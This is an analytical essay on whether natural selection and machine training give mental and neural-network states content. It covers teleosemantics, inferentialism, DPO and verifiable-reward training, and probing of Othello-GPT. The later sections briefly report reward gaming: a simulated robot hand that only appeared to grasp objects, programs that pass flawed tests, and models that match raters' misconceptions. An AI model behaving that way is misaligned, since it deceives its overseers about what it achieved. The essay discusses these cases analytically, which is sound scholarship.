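The philosopher Mason Cash argues in *The normativity problem* that selection cannot even account for the difference between correct and incorrect representation, which he considers already normative. A theory that appeals to functions has to specify them precisely enough for a state to be wrong. Cash thinks teleosemanticists can do this only by tacitly relying on human practices, especially citing beliefs and desires as reasons for actions. On this view, we say that the frog's state means *food* because we explain its snap as we would explain a person's reaching for a sandwich.

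This is partly right, because whether the frog's state means *food* or *small, dark and moving* depends partly on what we want to explain. But although people need human concepts to describe anything, what they describe need not depend on those concepts. We need clocks to say how long a dinosaur's egg took to hatch, though the egg would have taken just as long without clocks. Millikan's claim that selection fixes most contents within fairly narrow limits is a direct answer to Cash. If it is true, human practices at most help us choose among a few remaining candidates.

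Cash instead proposes that thoughts can be correct or incorrect only within human practices, and that natural selection explains how those practices arose. This avoids deriving an "ought" from a history. But it implies that no frog misrepresented anything before there were people, which is hard to accept if frogs were already snapping at things they could not eat.

### Valuing the truth

In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) accepts that no "ought" follows from a history of selection. Evolution favored certain hormones because they make people aggressive in competition, but that does not mean people ought to be aggressive. But Papineau denies that content needs an "ought". Selection gives beliefs the function of matching the world, and this is enough to make them true or false. Norms arise later, when people have some reason to value truth.

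People value truth for ordinary reasons. Doctors have a moral duty to find out which treatments work, and a football fan wants to know when the next match is. Anyone who values the truth about something also has reason to use methods that tend to reach it, such as consulting experts and considering alternatives. Papineau thinks this doesn't require a special kind of value for belief, just as the moral duty to drive carefully doesn't require a special kind of value for driving.

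It follows that some unjustified beliefs are not wrong to hold. Papineau describes John, who has an untreatable cancer that is common in his family. John feels well, assumes that he does not have it, and never takes the simple test that would tell him. The truth would only distress him and would make no practical difference to anyone. Papineau says that John has done nothing wrong. We can call his belief unjustified just as we can call a chess move weak. When we call a move weak, we assume that winning is worthwhile, but a player with no stake in the game, whose opponent would be badly upset to lose, may have no reason to play the strongest move.

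Papineau's main argument against a special norm of belief is that nobody can say how it would combine with other reasons. If John's lack of evidence gave him a separate reason to take the test, we should be able to ask whether that reason outweighs the distress. But it is hard to see what would make the reason strong or weak, apart from what the truth is worth to John or to other people.

Tanney objects that a believer's desire for the truth cannot explain why beliefs aim at it. Someone may stop seeing an astrologer because she wants the truth, but only if she also believes that horoscopes are unreliable. This explanation works only if that belief already aims at the truth. If we explained that aim by another desire for the truth, we would need yet another belief, and so on. Tanney concludes that aiming at the truth is part of what it is to be a belief, whatever the believer wants.

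Papineau answers the regress well by arguing that biological design makes beliefs aim at the truth. Their function is to help whichever desires are active select actions that will succeed, which requires them to carry information about the surroundings. So the woman's belief about horoscopes aims at the truth without her wanting it to.

The verdict on John is the weaker part of Papineau's view. Many people will think that the family history gives John *some* reason to doubt that he is healthy, even if he has better reasons not to find out. Papineau can agree that the family history is evidence, and that people can hardly help responding to evidence. But he can reply that people can hardly help blinking when something flies at their eyes either, and that someone who has bet money on not blinking ought not to blink. Readers who think that responding to evidence differs from a reflex in this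 respect will probably not be convinced.

### A standard without an "ought"

In a 2005 reply to Sellars and Brandom, translated into Spanish as *El padre, el hijo y la hija*, Millikan agrees with Brandom that how people are disposed to use a word does not determine its correct use. They disagree about what else could determine it, and Millikan traces the disagreement to two different comparisons in Sellars.

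Sellars often compared language to a game such as chess, with rules about what players ought to do, and Brandom develops this comparison. But Sellars also compared language to the dance of honeybees, which follows a pattern because bees with that pattern in their nervous systems did better. He thought that learning resembles this process, with new behavior corresponding to mutations and reward to natural selection. Millikan takes up the comparison with bees and argues that the one with chess is misleading. If everyone counts a move in chess as checkmate, then it is checkmate, so they cannot all be mistaken. But everyone could be mistaken about whether the sun will collapse, and Brandom wants to allow for that.

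For Millikan, a norm is just a measure that the facts can depart from, so even an average is a norm. The past uses that explain why a word or a way of thinking survived are another such measure. Whether a present use departs from them is a matter of fact. Saying that it does need not express disapproval, and some departures are improvements.

Millikan also argues that the standard cannot be entirely social. Someone who learned to think by learning a language would still benefit from it alone on a desert island. A bee that dances correctly could follow its own dance to the nectar. So a lone thinker's concepts can be in good or bad order, depending on how well they help the thinker deal with nature. Language itself, however, needs at least two people, and Millikan thinks its forms survive when they help speakers and hearers cooperate.

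This is a good answer to someone who doubts that selection can provide any standard, but it does not help with justification, and Millikan does not offer it as an "ought". The walker's mechanism meets the standard set by its history, which leaves open whether the walker should believe there is a snake.

O'Shea (2012), in *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, proposes that people need both kinds of standard. When someone sees a red cube, a sensory state represents the cube, and natural selection explains what would make that state correct. The person also judges that there is a red cube, and whether that judgment is correct depends on its place among reasons. O'Shea thinks Millikan's theory works well for the sensory state but runs into difficulty when Millikan extends it to the judgment. As O'Shea points out, Brandom accepts that people need only ordinary capacities,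 which conform to regularities, to take part in giving reasons, but denies that describing those regularities would mean the same as describing the norms. A naturalist can accept this and still try to explain causally what people do when they treat each other as bound by norms.

### A capacity for learning to infer

Hlobil (2022), in *Teleo-Inferentialism*, tries to derive norms of inference from biological functions. Hlobil thinks that each of the older theories has a serious problem that the other avoids. Teleosemantics has trouble with thoughts about democracy or complex numbers, because it is hard to say how the truth of such thoughts would have helped any mechanism perform its function. Inferentialism can distinguish these concepts easily, since each has its own role in reasoning, but Brandom gives no naturalistic account of the norms that define the role. Hlobil therefore combines two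 claims:

- The norms for inferring with a concept determine its content.
- The proper working of natural human capacities ultimately explains those norms.

People have to learn to reason about democracy, using a capacity for learning that they are born with. Suppose a child hears many conversations about elections and governments. According to Hlobil, she acquires the concept that a properly working human learner would acquire from the same experience. If such a learner would come to infer "this country holds regular elections" from "this country is a democracy", that is a good inference for the child too, even if she often gets it wrong. Her biology explains why the particular norms her society provides apply to her.

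The theory offers a new answer to Kripke's skeptic, who asks what makes it true that someone meant plus and not quus. Hlobil answers that a human whose learning capacity works properly will learn addition from ordinary arithmetic lessons. To teach quus, the lessons would have to mention that numbers above 56 get special treatment. Hlobil imagines a Martian for whom it is normal to learn quus from the ordinary lessons. A human with a learning defect could have exactly the same dispositions as the Martian but would be adding badly, while the Martian would be quadding well.

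Appealing to capacities deals with two of the problems Kripke raises about dispositions. The capacity to read aloud sets a standard even for books too long for anyone to finish, so a finite creature can have a capacity whose standard covers infinitely many cases. Someone who always misreads certain words still has that capacity, though imperfectly, so a disposition to make mistakes does not change what the person is doing.

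But the skeptic can ask why learning addition counts as *proper* working. Our ancestors did only finitely many sums, so their history of success fits both addition and a version of quus with a much higher threshold. Hlobil replies that it is a natural fact about humans that proper learning leads to addition, and that we may describe the learning capacity in evaluative terms, for example as defective unless it yields addition, but concedes that a description without such terms might not settle the matter. Hlobil therefore identifies the kind of fact that would answer the skeptic but assumes the standard that the skeptic wanted explained.

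Hlobil also leaves open what inference is for. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that the function of reasoning is to succeed in exchanges of arguments. If so, an inference that reliably persuades people might be good by that standard even though its premises do not support its conclusion. This would be the same problem as the walker's, but in reasoning. Hlobil needs the function of inference to be something close to finding the truth, which has not been settled. The theory also does not require a history of selection. Hlobil is neutral about what functions are, and says it would be enough if a good human life requires learning to reason.

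One of Hlobil's examples shows how other people can change which standard applies. Abby grows up on an island with parents who teach her British spelling. Her learning goes wrong, and by a fluke she spells every word the American way. Her parents die, and rescuers take her to America, where nobody corrects her. Hlobil says that she is still a bad speller of British English when she arrives, but that after living there for a while she becomes a good speller of American English, even though her spelling hasn't changed.

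### What a correction adds

Correction is a promising link between the origins of a word's use and the reasons for it. Speakers tend to drop the uses that others correct and keep the rest, so correction affects which uses survive. Someone who corrects a speaker also claims that the use was wrong, and the speaker can ask why.

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski imagines using the word "wire" to mean *hose* until someone corrects the mistake. During that time Demski does mean *hose*, because Demski is trying to make the word correspond to hoses. The word itself still does not mean *hose*, because society works to keep it for wires and has more influence than one speaker. The word and the speaker's intention have different histories, which explains how someone can mean one thing and say another.

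Correction can also favor beliefs for which people have reasons. Suppose a companion tells the walker that there are no snakes on this island, and the walker stops believing in the snake. If this happens often enough, the walker may start to look for better evidence before believing in snakes. Explaining this new habit would then require mentioning the reasons other people gave. The habit's origin and its justification would therefore overlap, which they did not when only bites and wasted effort shaped the walker's responses.

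However, this does not make the community right. A more powerful process is not necessarily better, and a crowd can correct someone who was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that a community's norms can be more or less reasonable, and that people can criticize and change them. So we also need to know what makes a correction right.

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski treats this problem as a question about how an AI system could learn norms from people. The main example is a child learning a language. The child learns a lot from what people say, but people make slips, so correct usage is not simply common usage. Adults recognize mistakes more reliably than they avoid them, but they cannot state all the rules, and the rules they can state have exceptions. Teachers make mistakes and dictionaries contain misprints. Since no single source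 is beyond correction, Demski argues that a learner should not treat even people's approval as the final standard.

A learner therefore has to accept feedback on its standards as well as its answers. "There was no snake" corrects one of the walker's beliefs, while "you take every rustle for a snake" corrects the way the walker forms them. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski calls the second kind process-level feedback, and says that people should be able to tell a system that a pattern of thinking is bad without spelling out its consequences. Demski wants this feedback to apply to the whole process, including the part that interprets feedback. A separate part that supervises the rest would be the easiest way to build this, but that part would itself be unsupervised.

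This is a plausible account of how a learner could come to have better standards than its teachers, but it does not define "better". A learner open to correction at every level could still settle on bad standards if the corrections were bad enough, and to judge the corrections bad we need a standard that does not come from them.

### Disagreements about content and about a word

Papineau distinguishes two senses of "norm". In the descriptive sense, a society has a norm if its members hold one another to some regular way of behaving. In the prescriptive sense, a norm exists only if people ought to behave that way. Millikan's biological norms are also descriptive, though they don't depend on a society.

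Papineau and Millikan therefore disagree mostly about the word "norm". Millikan uses it for the functions of beliefs, while Papineau would prefer to keep it for prescriptions. Both think that selection gave beliefs the function of matching the world, and neither thinks that this alone shows that people ought to have true beliefs.

They disagree with Cash about content, specifically about whether a frog's state could be false in a world without people. Papineau imagines a community of "schmelievers", whose states track the truth and guide action just as beliefs do, but who have no general rule that these states should be true. If they also never asked one another for reasons, their states could still be true or false on a teleosemantic theory, whereas on Brandom's theory they would respond reliably to the world without claiming anything about it. The two theories would differ on this however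 "norm" was defined.

The dispute over whether content comes from inference or from matching the world is partly about which kind of content a theory should explain. Hlobil wants to explain what makes a person's beliefs coherent or incoherent, and accepts that teleosemantics may be right about what perceptual states represent. Millikan and Brandom are harder to reconcile, because both try to explain what a belief is about.

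In the case of John and his cancer, Papineau and his critics can agree about what John believes, that the belief is false, and that he has not checked it. They disagree about whether this gives him any reason to check, and teleosemantics does not answer that question.

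## What does training select a network's internal states to track?

On a teleosemantic theory, a neural network's states have content only if something in the network's history gave them functions. Training is the obvious candidate, but it usually adjusts a single network that leaves no offspring, whereas natural selection acts on a population in which some organisms leave more offspring than others. Even if training does give functions to a language model's states, the model learns from text, so the states' function might be to track words, that is, to vary with the words rather than with the things people use them to talk about.

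### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

The usual way of shifting a network's weights to reduce its error is called gradient descent. The number that measures the error is the loss, and its slope is how fast it would change if a given weight did:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

Suppose an image classifier has a unit that responds a little more to horses than to other animals. When the image shows a horse, the unit's firing makes the right answer slightly more probable, so training strengthens the connections involved. After thousands of training steps, the unit responds strongly to horses because doing so lowered the loss. Similarly, hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* therefore treats training as artificial selection of weights. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks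 every weight a little at each step, so a connection stays strong only if training on the examples keeps restoring it.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes training as selection among patterns already inside the network. A large network starts with random weights, which contain many weak patterns. Gradient descent amplifies those that reduce the error, while the others fade. The paper compares this to a child's brain, which grows more connections than it needs and then loses some of them.

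Selection can also be defined without requiring a population. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, describes a lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter, and a target phrase. If we spin all the wheels once a second, the phrase should take about 10^25 years to appear. If every wheel that reaches its correct letter stays there, even the slowest version of the search takes about 10 minutes. There is only one lock and nobody copies it, but each letter is still there because it matched the target. Arthur calls this cumulative selection and counts neural networks among the examples. The definition requires that a system's features vary randomly, that some of its states persist longer than others, and that a state's persistence resembles that of the states just before it.

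Gradient descent does not fit the requirement of random variation very well. The program picks training examples at random, which makes the steps noisy, but it calculates the direction of each step. Natural selection has to try out variants, most of which fail. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) also describes gradient descent as variation and selection, but notes that biological evolution has no signal as informative as a gradient.

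The philosopher Justin Garson's theory of functions raises a different difficulty. In *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, Garson (2016) holds that a trait can acquire a function by helping its bearer persist, even without reproduction, but only within a population. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. One network training alone is not a population in this sense, but its parts might be. If two units could both learn to detect horses and one does so first, it reduces the remaining error, so the other unit's connections are strengthened less. However, units may not be the kind of individuals Garson has in mind.

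It still seems reasonable for a theory of content to count gradient descent as selection. Such a theory needs to explain why a state is present by citing what it did, and gradient descent allows this because each update depends on what the network's connections did with actual examples. It matters little that the updates were not blind. Shea's theory already lets learning from feedback stabilize a function, and a map can represent streets even though its cartographer does not correct it at random. Someone who insists on Garson's definition can reject this, but would then have to find a population inside the network or deny that its states have functions.

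But not every state acquires a function this way. Gradient descent can preserve a pattern of activity only because it shares weights with a useful one, just as natural selection preserved the heart's thumping sound because it favored hearts that pumped blood. A probe could find information in such a by-product even though training did not select it for carrying that information.

### A learner with nothing but text

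To help the learner with the Chinese dictionary, Harnad proposed connecting the symbols to two kinds of sensory representation. One kind would copy the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and the other would pick out the features that distinguish one category from another. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this connects one kind of representation to another without explaining how the sensory ones came to be about anything. So adding a camera to a language model would not by itself solve the problem.

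Bender and Koller thought the castaways would eventually expose the octopus, for example by asking how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions well, so Coelho Mollo and Millière strengthen the example by supposing that the octopus replies so well that nobody ever notices. The replies still seem to mean nothing to the octopus, so on this view, skill at conversation cannot settle whether its states are about coconuts.

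A causal link between a language model and coconuts is easier to establish. People write about coconuts because they have seen them, and their sentences partly reflect how the world is. Even word order does this to some extent, since people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered." Coelho Mollo and Millière add that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have heard or read about it from others. A language model is connected to coconuts in a similar way, through what people have written about them.

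Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) defend an externalist view of reference, on which "Paris" refers to Paris because of the word's history, whatever the speaker knows or has experienced. The history of a model's input may therefore be enough for the words it produces to refer. But this doesn't give content to anything inside the model, just as copying a letter about Paris produces a page about Paris without giving the photocopier any internal state that is about Paris.

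It is harder to show that training gives internal states a function that concerns coconuts or uranium. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models learn to predict tokens throughout training, even when developers train them to answer questions, so any implicit beliefs they have would be about which tokens go together. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that something can serve a more distant function by performing an immediate one. Heart muscle, for example, moves blood by contracting. Likewise, by predicting the next token, a model could be doing something that depends on how the world is, such as describing it accurately.

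### What predicting text could select for

In pre-training, the loss for each token is

loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. There is no term for the world in this formula. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that minimizing it may nevertheless select for states that track the world, if doing so is the cheapest way to predict the text.

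A model trained on sentences that say which of two towns is farther north could memorize every sentence, or it could store each town's latitude and compare them. With 100 towns and 20 ways to word each comparison, there are 4,950 pairs and 99,000 sentences, but only 100 latitudes. Storing the latitudes takes far fewer parameters, and it works for pairs that never appeared together in the training text. The same reasoning applies to compression, because the most compact description of a text often uses the structure of whatever produced it. A token to which a model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model with a lower loss can compress the text into a smaller file.

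If a model did learn the 100 numbers, a teleosemanticist could say that they persisted because they matched the towns' latitudes. The match would also be a structural correspondence, since the order of the numbers mirrors the order of the towns. Shea's theory allows such a correspondence to fix content, but only if the model exploits it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a serious possibility that models trained only on text represent the world in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to produce content about the world only in limited domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game. Games have fixed rules, whereas most text does not follow from any small set of hidden facts.

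*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies the same kind of theory but reaches a different result. It argues that current language models have serious difficulty meeting the requirement of a selection history, and concludes that the activations of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, or which pieces of text appear together.

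The town example shows why this is plausible. Rome is slightly farther north than New York, at about 41.9 degrees against 40.7, but many people would guess the opposite. If most sentences comparing the two cities made this mistake, a model with the correct latitude for Rome would have a higher loss on them than a model that placed Rome too far south. So training selects for agreement with what people wrote. On a theory like Millikan's, we ask what explains the success of the mechanism that uses the state, and here that mechanism succeeds when it predicts the right token.

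However, "co-occurrence statistics" may be too shallow a description of the 100 numbers. No sentence has to mention a latitude, and the numbers let the model handle pairs of towns that never occurred together. They work because they are arranged as the towns are, or at least as writers believe the towns are. In a transcript of a legal board game, what the text implies about the board cannot differ from what is true, because an illegal move would not be in the transcript. Ordinary text can reflect writers' false beliefs, so the argument from pre-training is strongest for domains in which writers almost never make mistakes.

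Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire a function within a single prompt. For example, someone might give a model a few color names with their numerical coordinates and ask for the coordinates of another color. The right answer depends on the color, and the model may in effect search for an internal state that produces that answer. This seems to be the weakest of their proposals. The model's weights do not change, and the state does not outlast the prompt, so it is hard to identify a past success that explains why the state is there.

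### Training for factual accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière put more weight on post-training. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use these choices to train a second model that predicts people's ratings, and then adjust the language model to earn high ratings from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the second model. For a question q, a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, its loss is

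L = −log σ( β [ log( π(A|q) / π₀(A|q) ) − log( π(B|q) / π₀(B|q) ) ] )

averaged over all the comparisons. Here π(A|q) is the probability that the model now gives to answer A, and π₀(A|q) is the probability that a frozen copy from before this training gives to it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that controls how far the model drifts from the copy.

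Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", A is "Canberra", B is "Sydney", and β is 1. At first the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of "Canberra" and halves that of "Sydney", σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss would also fall to 0.22 if the probability of "Canberra" fell to half its original value and that of "Sydney" to an eighth. DPO rewards an increase in the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with where the model started.

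In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the judges rank answers only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain. Training strengthens internal states that carry information about Australia because that information helps the model favor the true answer. This gives those states the function of tracking facts about Australia, and if the model later answers "Sydney", some state has failed at its function. A model that often makes things up can still have such states, because a state needs only some past successes to have a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training for helpfulness could have a similar effect, since whether advice helps someone depends on more than its wording.

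Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as post-training could make the difference between states that are about the world and states that are not. Models are already impressive before post-training, so it can't be what makes them impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are separate matters. A frog's visual system has content, though it can't write an essay. They hold that post-training adds a new standard of success.

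The answer is consistent, but it has a surprising consequence, which they accept. A model that only went through pre-training could, by an extraordinary coincidence, end up with the same weights as one that also had preference training. The two models would always give the same answers, yet any states that got their content from preference training in the second model would lack that content in the first.

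### When the raters are wrong

The DPO loss contains only two answers and a label marking which one a person preferred, with no term for Canberra itself. If the rater had mistakenly chosen "Sydney", the change that lowered the loss to 0.22 would have raised it to 1.61. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations toward human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their annotations of the model's output. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly observes that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the data and feedback, who can distort those truths.

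Suppose raters compare a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions, and choose the false one 8 times. A state that tracks what the raters believe will favor the rewarded answer on all 100 questions, while one that tracks the facts will favor it on 92. A model that favors the true answer with the same confidence on every question can't get its average loss below about 0.28, but a model that also predicts the raters' mistakes can get close to zero.

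Teleosemantics can explain how a signal keeps its meaning despite frequent errors. In Papineau's example, a vervet call still means *eagle* even if 95 of 100 calls are false alarms. Looking up does a vervet no good when there is no eagle, so the false alarms played no part in preserving the call. A rater's mistakes differ because a model gets the same reward for repeating them as for a true answer, and a penalty for contradicting them. On a theory that bases content on the conditions behind past rewards, the raters' beliefs therefore have a better claim than the facts to be the content.

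How much better depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. No internal state could predict when a tired rater will click the wrong button on a new question, but a model could easily have learned from its training text the mistakes that come from a common misconception. The table gives the expected number of rewards on 100 new questions of the same kind.

| The raters' 8 mistakes | State that tracks the facts | State that tracks common opinion |
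|---|---|---|
| All slips | 92 | 92 |
| 6 misconceptions and 2 slips | 92 | 98 |
| All misconceptions | 92 | 100 |

If all the mistakes are slips, or if the raters make none, common opinion agrees with the facts on these questions, and we cannot use the numbers to determine which of them the state represents. We then have to ask which of two things that always occur together explains the reward, as with Fodor's flies and dark specks. Neander's condition favors the raters' beliefs, because the model responds to facts only as a means of matching what raters think. Artiga's method may favor the facts, since the fact that Canberra is the capital explains why raters believe it, and not the reverse.

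Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, thinks that any appeal to raters is too indirect. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, but a false answer has no consequence for a language model unless somebody marks it down, so the model's selection history is connected to the world through the raters. According to Cojocariu, teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to feed and flee, and it loses persuasive force when the standard of success is linguistic.

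Training that relies on a trainer's beliefs does not always produce states about those beliefs. A handler training a dog to find truffles rewards the dog when the handler believes it has found one. The dog's states are still plausibly about truffles, because the handler digs and checks. It also does not seem to matter that the training history runs through other minds. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski traces a chain in which evolution optimized a person, the person optimized the gradient-descent algorithm, and gradient descent optimized the language model, but he sees no need for a theory of meaning to require such a chain.

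Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had learned to stop tapping in response to tiny movements that people made when the count reached the number they expected. His trainer had rewarded him for correct sums, but the rewards produced an internal state that tracked the questioner's movements instead of the arithmetic.

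The dispute over post-training probably has different answers for different states of a model. Where raters look things up, as the truffle hunter checks by digging, the facts regularly determine the reward, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's account is convincing. Where raters rely on a shared misconception, the ICML paper's account fits the training history better. Saying that even these states are supposed to track the facts, because the developers wanted a truthful model, bases the states' function on the developers' intention rather than on what training rewarded.

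### Appropriate texts

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, proposes that language models represent a class of appropriate texts, rather than the world or language as such. A model's makers construct this class by removing duplicated paragraphs and texts with blacklisted words, filtering out writing that does not sufficiently resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and later training the model to produce text that people rate highly. The result is a model of how an acceptable answer would read, and Ruyant regards most of the answers it generates as fictitious members of the class. On this view, talking to a chatbot is a kind of fiction that relies heavily on the user's imagination, although a text can have real effects once somebody adopts and acts on it.

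Ruyant arrives at this by treating a language model as philosophers of science treat a scientific model or a map. Ruyant favors the view that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents, and the model's makers help establish those norms. Resemblance doesn't determine it, since an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. Nor does the user's intention, since someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with that map is misusing it.

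This explains the rater example. An answer that repeats a common misconception can belong to the class of texts that raters find appropriate, so the model has represented its target correctly even though the answer is false. But norms of use depend on people, so Ruyant's account doesn't explain what a state inside the model would be about if nobody used the model. The account also allows such states to be about the world. A novelist who wants to write a convincing letter from a ship's captain may need to know where the ship could have been, and a network that produces acceptable answers about Australia may need a state that tracks Australia.

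*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* also bases function on use, but gets a different result. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if developers trained it only to predict the next token. All 8 answers that repeat the raters' mistakes would then be errors. The drawback is that the content can change when the users change, as with the horse detector that a farmer uses to count cows.

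### Success that no rater decides

Since 2025, developers have relied much more on rewards for answers that a program can check. In one common method, a model writes several answers to the same problem, a checker scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. If a model writes 8 programs, and 2 pass all the tests and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The passing programs are then 0.75 above the average and the failing ones 0.25 below. DeepSeek used this method to train its R1 model, released in January 2025, on mathematics problems with known answers and on programming problems whose solutions could be tested.

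This resembles natural selection more closely than the adjustment of a single output does. The model tries out variants, and how much training reinforces a successful program depends on how the others did, since none is above average if all 8 pass. That is close to the interaction Garson requires, although the programs themselves don't survive, only the model's tendency to write such programs. *Machine learning, functions and goals* identifies another difference. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for, so it can produce a system that uses the effects of its outputs on its later inputs. For example, a coding model can run a program, read the error message and try again.

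When tests set the reward instead of raters, the numbers in the rater example also reverse, and the raters' beliefs are no longer the better candidate for what the network's state tracks. Suppose that raters misjudge 8 of 100 programs. If the tests are sound, a state that tracks whether the programs work matches the reward on all 100, while one that tracks the raters' opinions matches it on only 92.

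Tests can take the place of raters. If the tests for a calendar program never include a leap year, a program that gives every February 28 days will pass them all. Training then favors states that track whether a program passes the tests over states that track whether it is correct. The test writers' mistake becomes part of the standard, just as raters' mistakes do.

A proof checker leaves less room for rewarding answers that merely look persuasive. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, accepts a proof only if the conclusion follows. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems from rewards based on Lean's checks. But the formal statement can still differ from what a mathematician meant. In Lean's standard library, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a carelessly written statement can have an easy proof that has nothing to do with the intended problem.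 Mathematical success is also a difficult case for theories like Neander's, on which a state represents one of its causes, because numbers do not cause anything.

A robot body does not by itself give a network's internal states new content about the world, even though robots seem to have the clearest contact with it. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps and a separate controller moves the robot. Nobody trains the language model on whether the robot succeeds, so, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, its states keep whatever content they had before. They make a similar point about CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP receives pixels as well as words, but it succeeds whenever it pairs them correctly, so it is doubtful that its states have functions beyond the matching task.

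In a later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider vision-language-action models more promising. These include Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence, which learn from images, language, the robot's sense of its own position and records of its movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training keeps some of these models' internal states because they help the robot bring about a certain result. However, much of this training consists of imitating recorded demonstrations, so the model is directly trained to match what a human operator did. Results affect training more directly when the robot also learns from its own attempts, as in the π*0.6 model that Physical Intelligence described in November 2025.

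A person or a sensor still has to detect the result before training can reward it. In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2017, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. A sensor that weighed what the hand was holding would have prevented this particular trick. A state can have the function of tracking whether the hand has grasped the object only if actually grasping it affects the reward differently from merely appearing to.

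Selecting for success of this kind may also produce states whose contents people have no words for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network could divide up the world in ways that matter for prediction, reward or control but do not match human concepts, even if it learned from human data. A robot's state might track whether its gripper can lift an object from the left without tipping it over. Some cups, some shoes and a few small books would fit that category. A researcher who looked only for a state that meant *cup* would wrongly conclude that the robot often misidentified cups.

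## What have experiments inside trained networks shown?

Suppose a network's activations vary with whether a word is a noun or a verb. Harding sets three conditions for saying that they represent the word's part of speech:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

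Harding proposes an experimental test for each condition. For Information, the test is whether a probe succeeds on inputs that were not in its own training set. The probe's average loss L then sets a minimum for the information that the activations h carry about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L

If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. A failed probe shows much less, because a better one might have succeeded.

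To test Use, the researcher removes the information and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing the information about whether the subject is singular leaves the two verbs equally likely, the model was probably using it. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the researcher has disturbed something else.

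The test for Misrepresentation corrects the activation instead of degrading it. For BERT and "waltzes", a researcher would change the activation until probes classified the word as a noun, while keeping the outputs of probes for other properties the same. If BERT then assigned a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation had misrepresented the word.

A philosopher who thinks that representing is just carrying information could accept a successful probe as sufficient evidence of representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that, on this view, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. Most other theories also require Use, and experiments have gradually moved toward testing for it.

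### What probes can read

The best-studied case is a network trained on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, such as A4, without the rules or a board.

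In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorization, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that started with it. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, but the copy's error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%. Yetman argues that a look-up table of memorized sequences could not explain this.

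Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only take fixed weighted sums of the activation's values, did badly. A small nonlinear network did much better, so they concluded that the model encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe works almost perfectly if it labels pieces "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of "black" or "white" (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023).

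| Probe | What it reads | Error in the untrained network | Error in the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, linear | Black, white or empty | 27.6% | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues, nonlinear | Black, white or empty | 26.2% | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues, linear | Mine, yours or empty | 65.6% | 0.4% |

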